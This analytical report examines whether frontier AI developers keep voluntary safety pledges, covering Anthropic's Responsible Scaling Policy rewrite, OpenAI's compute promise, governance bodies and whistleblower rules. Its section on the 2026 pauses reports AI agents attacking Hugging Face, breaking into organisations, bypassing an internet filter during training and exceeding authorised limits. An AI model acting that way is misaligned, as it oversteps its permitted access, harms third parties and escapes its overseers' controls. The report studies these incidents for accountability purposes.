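The promise seems to have stopped binding companies once its deadline passed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in its December update. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

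The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. The most demanding part was a commitment not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set. Outsiders can check whether a company has set thresholds, but they would need the company's own test results to know whether a model had crossed one.

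Outsiders can also see whether a model came out before its safety report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public and published a report on it about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's answer has some support in the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. Google's answer is weaker, because calling a release experimental doesn't change what the public can do with the model. Wang and colleagues had given Google six of the seven points for public reporting, but they checked only whether a report existed, not whether it came out on time.

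### The 2026 AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on public documents and survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert chose how to weight them. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. This table uses the Future of Life Institute's published grades by area.

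| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Existential safety covers plans for preventing advanced AI from escaping human control or causing a comparable catastrophe. The best grades were for information sharing, which outsiders can observe most directly.

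The experts graded companies against their own idea of good practice, so a company that promised little could get an F without breaking a promise, and one that promised a lot could come first despite breaking several. The press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), compares practices with pledges in its title, but a low grade doesn't establish a breach. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven experts runs another campaign group, so the grades probably reflect stricter standards than the industry would choose. The scores also don't certify how safely any model performs in use (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

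The index is more useful for tracking revisions, because anyone can compare an old policy with its replacement. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do.

### No comparison group

Wang and colleagues conclude that the White House commitments were too vague, that some didn't suit the companies that signed them, and that the public had no way to verify most of them. They question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

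Defenders of the pledges can reply that an average of 52% might be a success if, for example, the same companies would have scored 30% without them. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to their models for testing, the kind of information sharing they had promised a year earlier.

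But the companies might have scored 52% without signing anything. All 16 earned the point for describing what their models can do, which companies do anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies' conduct before July 2023 or any company that never signed, so their study can't show whether signing made a difference. The progress reports they want from companies might not settle this either, because a company has an interest in exaggerating what a pledge changed.

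None of the other assessments has a proper comparison group either. METR and The Midas Project tracked only companies that had signed. The Future of Life Institute graded two companies that made no promise at Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and both ranked above Mistral, which did. Two companies are too few to support a conclusion, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares voluntary commitments by AI developers with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and US rules for medical devices. Rost says his six cases can reveal patterns but can't establish causes, because the most capable AI systems also have the weakest institutions.

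Researchers could better test whether signing mattered by using documents that already exist. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after the first seven companies, so they could apply the same 30 tests to all eight as they stood in mid-2023 and again just before Apple signed. If the seven had improved much more than Apple, that would be some evidence that signing mattered, though Apple is an unusual company and a poor comparison for OpenAI. The tests would also cover only what companies publish. To learn whether a pledge changed how a company protects its model weights or allocates its chips, researchers would need its internal records from before and after it signed.

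## AI safety pledges tested by competition

Without those internal records, outsiders have to rely on leaks, resignations and companies' own explanations. These sources have revealed a good deal about Anthropic's pledge to pause, less about OpenAI's pledge of computing power, and very little about the pauses that both companies announced in 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at ASL-3 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs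 that it could copy itself and act without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

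Under the policy, the board had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. The company expected most changes to be small, but said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the pledge as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, point out that the same version broadened an exception to the pledge. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US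 government.

### What the pledge changed while it stood

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's testers had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it hadn't proved that the model was dangerous.

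Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the best inside account of how much the policy mattered. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy required them.

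Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to build them into the products and keep them cheap to run. The cloud companies that resell the models had to run the classifiers too, and someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, but a written standard gave them a common goal. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

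This is unusually direct evidence that the commitment was binding, because Karnofsky compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But he has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was defending his own work. OpenAI also added safeguards against biological misuse to a new product two months after Anthropic did, so a careful developer might have done something similar without a commitment. That comparison is imperfect too, because OpenAI was following its own safety framework.

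The policy seems to have done less for security. Karnofsky says it sped up hiring and investment, but that staff were confused about what the ASL-3 standard required. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from that standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the exclusion hardly affected the overall risk. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic may simply have read the standard more closely because it was about to apply it.

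### Why Anthropic dropped it

The next safety levels would have been far more demanding. Staff generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic would probably have lost its place among the frontier developers during a pause that long.

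Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. It lists the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, in two situations:

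- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good.

A company in a close race can't meet the first condition, and it will rarely know enough about its rivals' safeguards to be sure of the second.

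Anthropic's main argument is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky doesn't think more trust between companies would solve this, because he believes some developers close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

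Karnofsky also argues that the pledge made honest assessment harder. If staff know that declaring a model dangerous will trigger a ruinous pause, they have a reason to decide that it isn't. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to publish an argument that the company had dealt with the resulting risks. The episode fits Karnofsky's account of the incentive, although the rewrite probably wasn't a response to this one model, since he had been pressing for it since February 2025 and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

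### Breach or revision

Anthropic revised its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it announced and published. No evidence has emerged that it trained or released a model in violation of the pledge before then. Critics object that employees had described the pledge as something the company could not simply revise away.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects evidence about the policy, including an account from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. These were private conversations, so the public has only Habryka's word for them.

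When a commenter complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the commenter of not having read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that the company would never change them. That is a fair reading of his reply, but it would not have reassured a reader much who wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop.

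Karnofsky replies that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did nothing to correct that impression. The company had reason not to, because a pledge earns more goodwill when people believe it is binding.

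Few of these critics wanted the company to keep its word in all circumstances. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still face consequences for having made the promise. His position makes sense if promises are to have any force. Companies break pledges only when they have a reason to, so if the public forgives every breach that has a good reason, it will forgive most breaches.

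A pledge that a company can revise still restrains it as long as keeping the pledge is easier than changing it. For Anthropic, changing it involved a year of internal work, board approval and a public dispute. The pledge was apparently strong enough to make the company build expensive classifiers, but not to keep it committed when it faced the prospect of a pause lasting years. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%.

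Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old pledge would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value Anthropic's additions: a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. They note that both still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

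The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are explicitly not commitments, yet staff have met some of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, almost three months before the target date. The system had to do at least as well as the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme. This is some evidence that a public goal can motivate staff even when missing it has no set consequence. But Anthropic picked goals it thought it could reach, and it graded the result itself.

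### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI has never published a revision of its July 2023 promise to give superalignment research 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". How much it owed depends on whether that means the compute it had when it made the promise or the compute it has now. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and has a million now, it would owe 20,000 chips on the first reading and 200,000 on the second.

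| Reading of the pledge | Chips in use for safety, on average |
|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips, for all four years | 20,000 |
| 20% of the 2023 chips' capacity for one year, spread over four | 5,000 |
| 20% of all the chips it has now | 200,000 |

The promise could be read in the first two ways from the start. The third reading became plausible only later, when OpenAI described the promise differently. Outsiders can't calculate how much computing power any of the three readings would require, because the company didn't say how much it had secured. Any chips given to the Superalignment team were unavailable to other teams for ChatGPT or the next model.

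The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe AI and did not complain about resources. Three days later Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Kahn's report on the missing compute appeared the following week.

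Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but gave no figures. That July, five US senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge. It answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the whole company. Altman repeated this publicly on 1 August, prefacing it with "as we said last july".

OpenAI's original promise, made the previous July, was about one research problem. The new version covered "safety" in general, which could include filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing a product before launch, work that OpenAI had to do anyway to sell its products. The stated share may have grown, but the promise became much easier to keep. OpenAI presented the new version as a repetition of the original, while Anthropic at least told readers that it was changing its pledge.

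OpenAI probably broke the original pledge. Leike's public complaint about compute fits the accounts of Kahn's anonymous sources, though they may all have been describing the same few disputes. The four-year period doesn't end until July 2027, so the company could still claim that it meant to deliver most of the chips near the end. That defence is weak because the team that was supposed to use them no longer exists.

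The pledge may still have had some effect. It helped launch a team that published research and attract people who wanted to work on the problem, and OpenAI gave $10 million in grants to outside researchers. OpenAI could have done all of this without the 20% figure, which mattered most to the people who later found that they couldn't get the promised compute.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations. Both developers then stopped some of their work. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and the Press Trust of India's report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In the table, reinforcement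 learning means training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

| Date of statement | Company | What it said it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier exercises in reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
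| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

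Outsiders could confirm the incidents more easily than the pauses. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and METR published its own investigation of how the agents had behaved. A halted training run has no victim to report it and leaves no public trace. A cloud provider might notice idle chips, but a developer can easily use them for something else. The reason for the September pause was also unclear to outsiders. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

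The incidents probably caused most of these pauses. The pauses came within weeks of the attacks and targeted the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. Anthropic had no pledge that clearly required it to stop. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause, since agents that break into other people's computers invite lawsuits and investigations. Chemical companies have similar reasons to prevent explosions.

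One earlier step looks more like the effect of a pledge. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the highest risk level for hacking in its safety framework, "Critical". It paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so the company did roughly what it had promised. But it had discovered its agents' part in the July attack less than three weeks earlier, and it might have tightened its controls without any framework.

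Anthropic says its latest pause didn't follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, and that more than 100 further employees are due to move.

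Anthropic has therefore paused even after giving up its pledge to do so. This supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the pledge didn't mean going ahead regardless of risk. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because six weeks is far shorter than the years the old pledge might have required, and OpenAI had also been holding models back that autumn, which may have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei does call the delays costly, but six weeks is hardly an extended period.

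Outsiders can see whether a new model comes out, but they can't confirm that training would have begun in November, so they can't tell how much of the delay is a sacrifice rather than an ordinary change of schedule. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Its staff will know whether it keeps that promise, and so may any outside evaluators who work inside the company.

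### What breaking or dropping a pledge has cost

Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate more than doubled in the two months after it rewrote its safety pledge, even though the change was public and newspapers reported it as a retreat on safety. If reputation enforces AI pledges, the rewrite should have hurt the company.

This rules out a commercial disaster but little else. Anthropic's coding tools were selling extremely fast, and nobody knows how fast they would have sold if the company had kept the pledge. If revenue grew by 110% but would otherwise have grown by 130%, the company lost a lot of revenue and no outsider could detect it. Still, it isn't obvious why customers would leave, since the coding assistant they buy is the same whether or not its maker has promised to stop before some future model.

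Investors provide a little evidence in the other direction. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news of the November delay. Shareholders may have thought that a six-week delay was worth accepting to avoid an accident or a harsh new law. A single jump proves little, especially for a share that had been trading for less than two weeks. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day and then fallen to around $1.3 trillion before news of the pause.

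Reputation seems to matter more in hiring. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, within two weeks of explaining why he had left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He also said OpenAI's leaders had supported that work, so his move can't be counted as a protest.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, a pledge can influence rivals through the job market. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic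 wants to hear it. Nobody has published figures on whether the February rewrite led recruits to turn Anthropic down or staff to leave.

The original policy had considerable influence on other companies and governments, and that influence outlasted the pledge. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic hasn't obviously lost its place in policy debates either. It signed the White House accord in September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish proposals on how fast AI development should go.

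Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July, the Future of Life Institute's experts had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. Anthropic's example may have made this easier, but the companies faced the same competition and might have made the same decision without it.

The clearest loss is trust among people who work on AI safety. Nolan describes mounting criticism from this community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. Some had been disappointed before. Mowshowitz recalls that many people understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some made career decisions on that basis, before the company began releasing some of the world's strongest models. He now treats its commitments as statements of intent.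 These critics can make it harder for Anthropic to recruit or to win support for its next promise, but few of them are large customers or shareholders. Even a breach that everybody detects may go largely unpunished if the people who care about it have little power to penalize the company.

In the same week that it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic kept a different promise. The Pentagon wanted it to lift restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the US government told its agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic couldn't have given in quietly, because the Pentagon would have known at once and the dispute was already public. It was also responding to a demand that a customer had already made. Mowshowitz puts more hope in stands that a company takes on the spot than in promises to take one later.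 The pause pledge was a promise to act later, and it would have been tested hardest during evaluations and training runs that only Anthropic could see.

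## Boards, trusts and staff who can invoke a pledge

Anthropic's staff can see training runs that outsiders can't, and a published pledge gives them something to cite. Suppose an engineer thinks a model needs another month of tests. Without a pledge, she can offer only her opinion, which her manager can overrule. If the company has promised to finish certain tests before any release, she can ask whether it has finished them. The manager then has to finish the tests, get the promise changed or break it with her knowledge. Karnofsky saw colleagues at Anthropic use the company's policy similarly to defend safeguards.

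Testimony from the Musk trial gives a clearer example. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review, and that she didn't believe him. This is only her account, but if it is right, the rule was strong enough that skipping it required an excuse and, unlike a general promise to be careful, specific enough that she could check the excuse with the lawyers.

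A pledge gives staff little help on matters it leaves open. OpenAI's safety framework left the safeguards for its highest risk level to a later update. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at that level without making that update. An engineer who thought the new controls were too weak would have had no published standard to compare them with.

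Citing a rule also achieves little unless somebody above the manager is willing to enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each created a body for this purpose, and its members have a duty to consider more than profit.

### Anthropic's trust and its share classes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three eventually, and would get advance notice of certain major board decisions. Its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan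 Kingston noted in an online discussion of the trust's influence.

A US company has to file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
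| F (a single share) | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined on general matters. If investors wanted Anthropic to drop a costly promise that the founders wished to keep, the founders could refuse, but the share would not protect the promise if the founders changed their minds.

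The trust could in principle restrain the founders, but only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn of the problem and persuade or replace their directors, who would have to instruct the managers before the launch. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee.

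The founders may also be able to get around the trust. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who had given up the most money would have the most influence. They might care more about the company's mission than other staff, although their chosen charities also gain when the share price rises. The founders' and employees' special shares lapse once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Investors also had a way around the trust, at least before the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper which found that a large enough majority of them held a "kill switch" over the arrangement.

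No public record shows that the trust or its directors have stopped or delayed a release. In February 2026, the board approved the rewrite that dropped the pause pledge, seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority. Amodei announced the delay of November 2026 himself, and outsiders can't tell whether any director pressed for it.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest version of that list.

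The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' profits against their public purpose. The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, with a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, isn't on the company's board but may attend its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments.

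These undertakings are stronger than an ordinary pledge because OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court. Neither side can end the California agreement alone. Senior managers also have to be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, so the staff can ask questions that the public can't. The protection could still weaken, because the foundation may choose to give up its controlling shares. A critic quoted by Fortune also expected OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

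Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony, which came out only because Musk had sued, is the best public evidence that a body outside management has held back a frontier model. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that few details are public. If the managers already had doubts about those models, they might have waited without being asked.

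The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like management's own. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explains the decision without mentioning the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for it but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company.

OpenAI had trouble confining its agents even before they attacked Hugging Face in July, and outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about those earlier problems. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according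 to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement.

| Body | Could it stop a release? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by instructing managers | No known case |
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | No known case |
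| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes, directly | Two formal requests for delay, and some informal delays |
| OpenAI's foundation board | Yes, through its committee or by replacing the company's directors | Only the committee's delays |
| State attorneys general | Only by persuading OpenAI or a court | No known case |

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had even more freedom to put safety first, because its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who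 held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

The employees had money at stake because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. But money wasn't the only motive. Murati had serious complaints about Altman but still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

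OpenAI's directors gave the public and the staff very little evidence for removing Sam Altman. Yet Ilya Sutskever, then a director, had spent months gathering evidence before the vote, Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. An accusation of poor candour is hard for employees to assess. If the board had named a written safety rule and the date on which Altman broke it, some employees might have taken its side, even though their shares would have been just as much at risk.

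The directors never publicly accused Altman of breaking a safety pledge, so the crisis wasn't a direct test of one. But it shows that a board's legal powers can have little effect if nearly all the company's staff would rather leave than accept its decision. A board that blocked an important launch for a year could face the same threat. Staff had to accept much less in the two delays Kolter described than in the removal of their chief executive.

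Employees could use the same power to defend a pledge. If several hundred engineers threatened to leave unless a company honoured its promise, managers would have to listen. So far, most of those who have left over safety have left one at a time.

### What staff have been free to say

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements and said it would not take their shares. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from reporting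 to regulators.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said the company wouldn't enforce them. Anthropic then wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that such terms must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

These agreements matter for unverifiable pledges because former employees are best placed to reveal a breach. They know what happened and no longer depend on the company for a salary. But a company that can take back their shares can keep them quiet for years, and outsiders may read their silence as a sign that the company has kept its pledge.

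In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that bar criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish people who revealed confidential information to the press after other channels had failed.

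Another staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. Such letters let employees press for a new policy without showing that the company broke a promise. Revealing a broken promise is far riskier because it usually requires an employee to disclose confidential facts.

Several safety researchers resigned in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't describe a broken commitment. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving days before the Hugging Face attack. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", CBS News reported.

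When someone resigns in protest, outsiders learn that a well-informed person is worried, but seldom what the company did. Leike's 2024 complaint about computing power was unusual because he named a resource that his company had publicly promised. Someone who resigns also can no longer object from inside the company. But the company loses a skilled employee, which may hurt it more than bad publicity if that person joins a rival.

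The Standard reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three people for mishandling "sensitive" information. Whatever the three did, colleagues who stayed will have noticed, and they have to consider what happens to people who talk.

### Whistleblower protection in California and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

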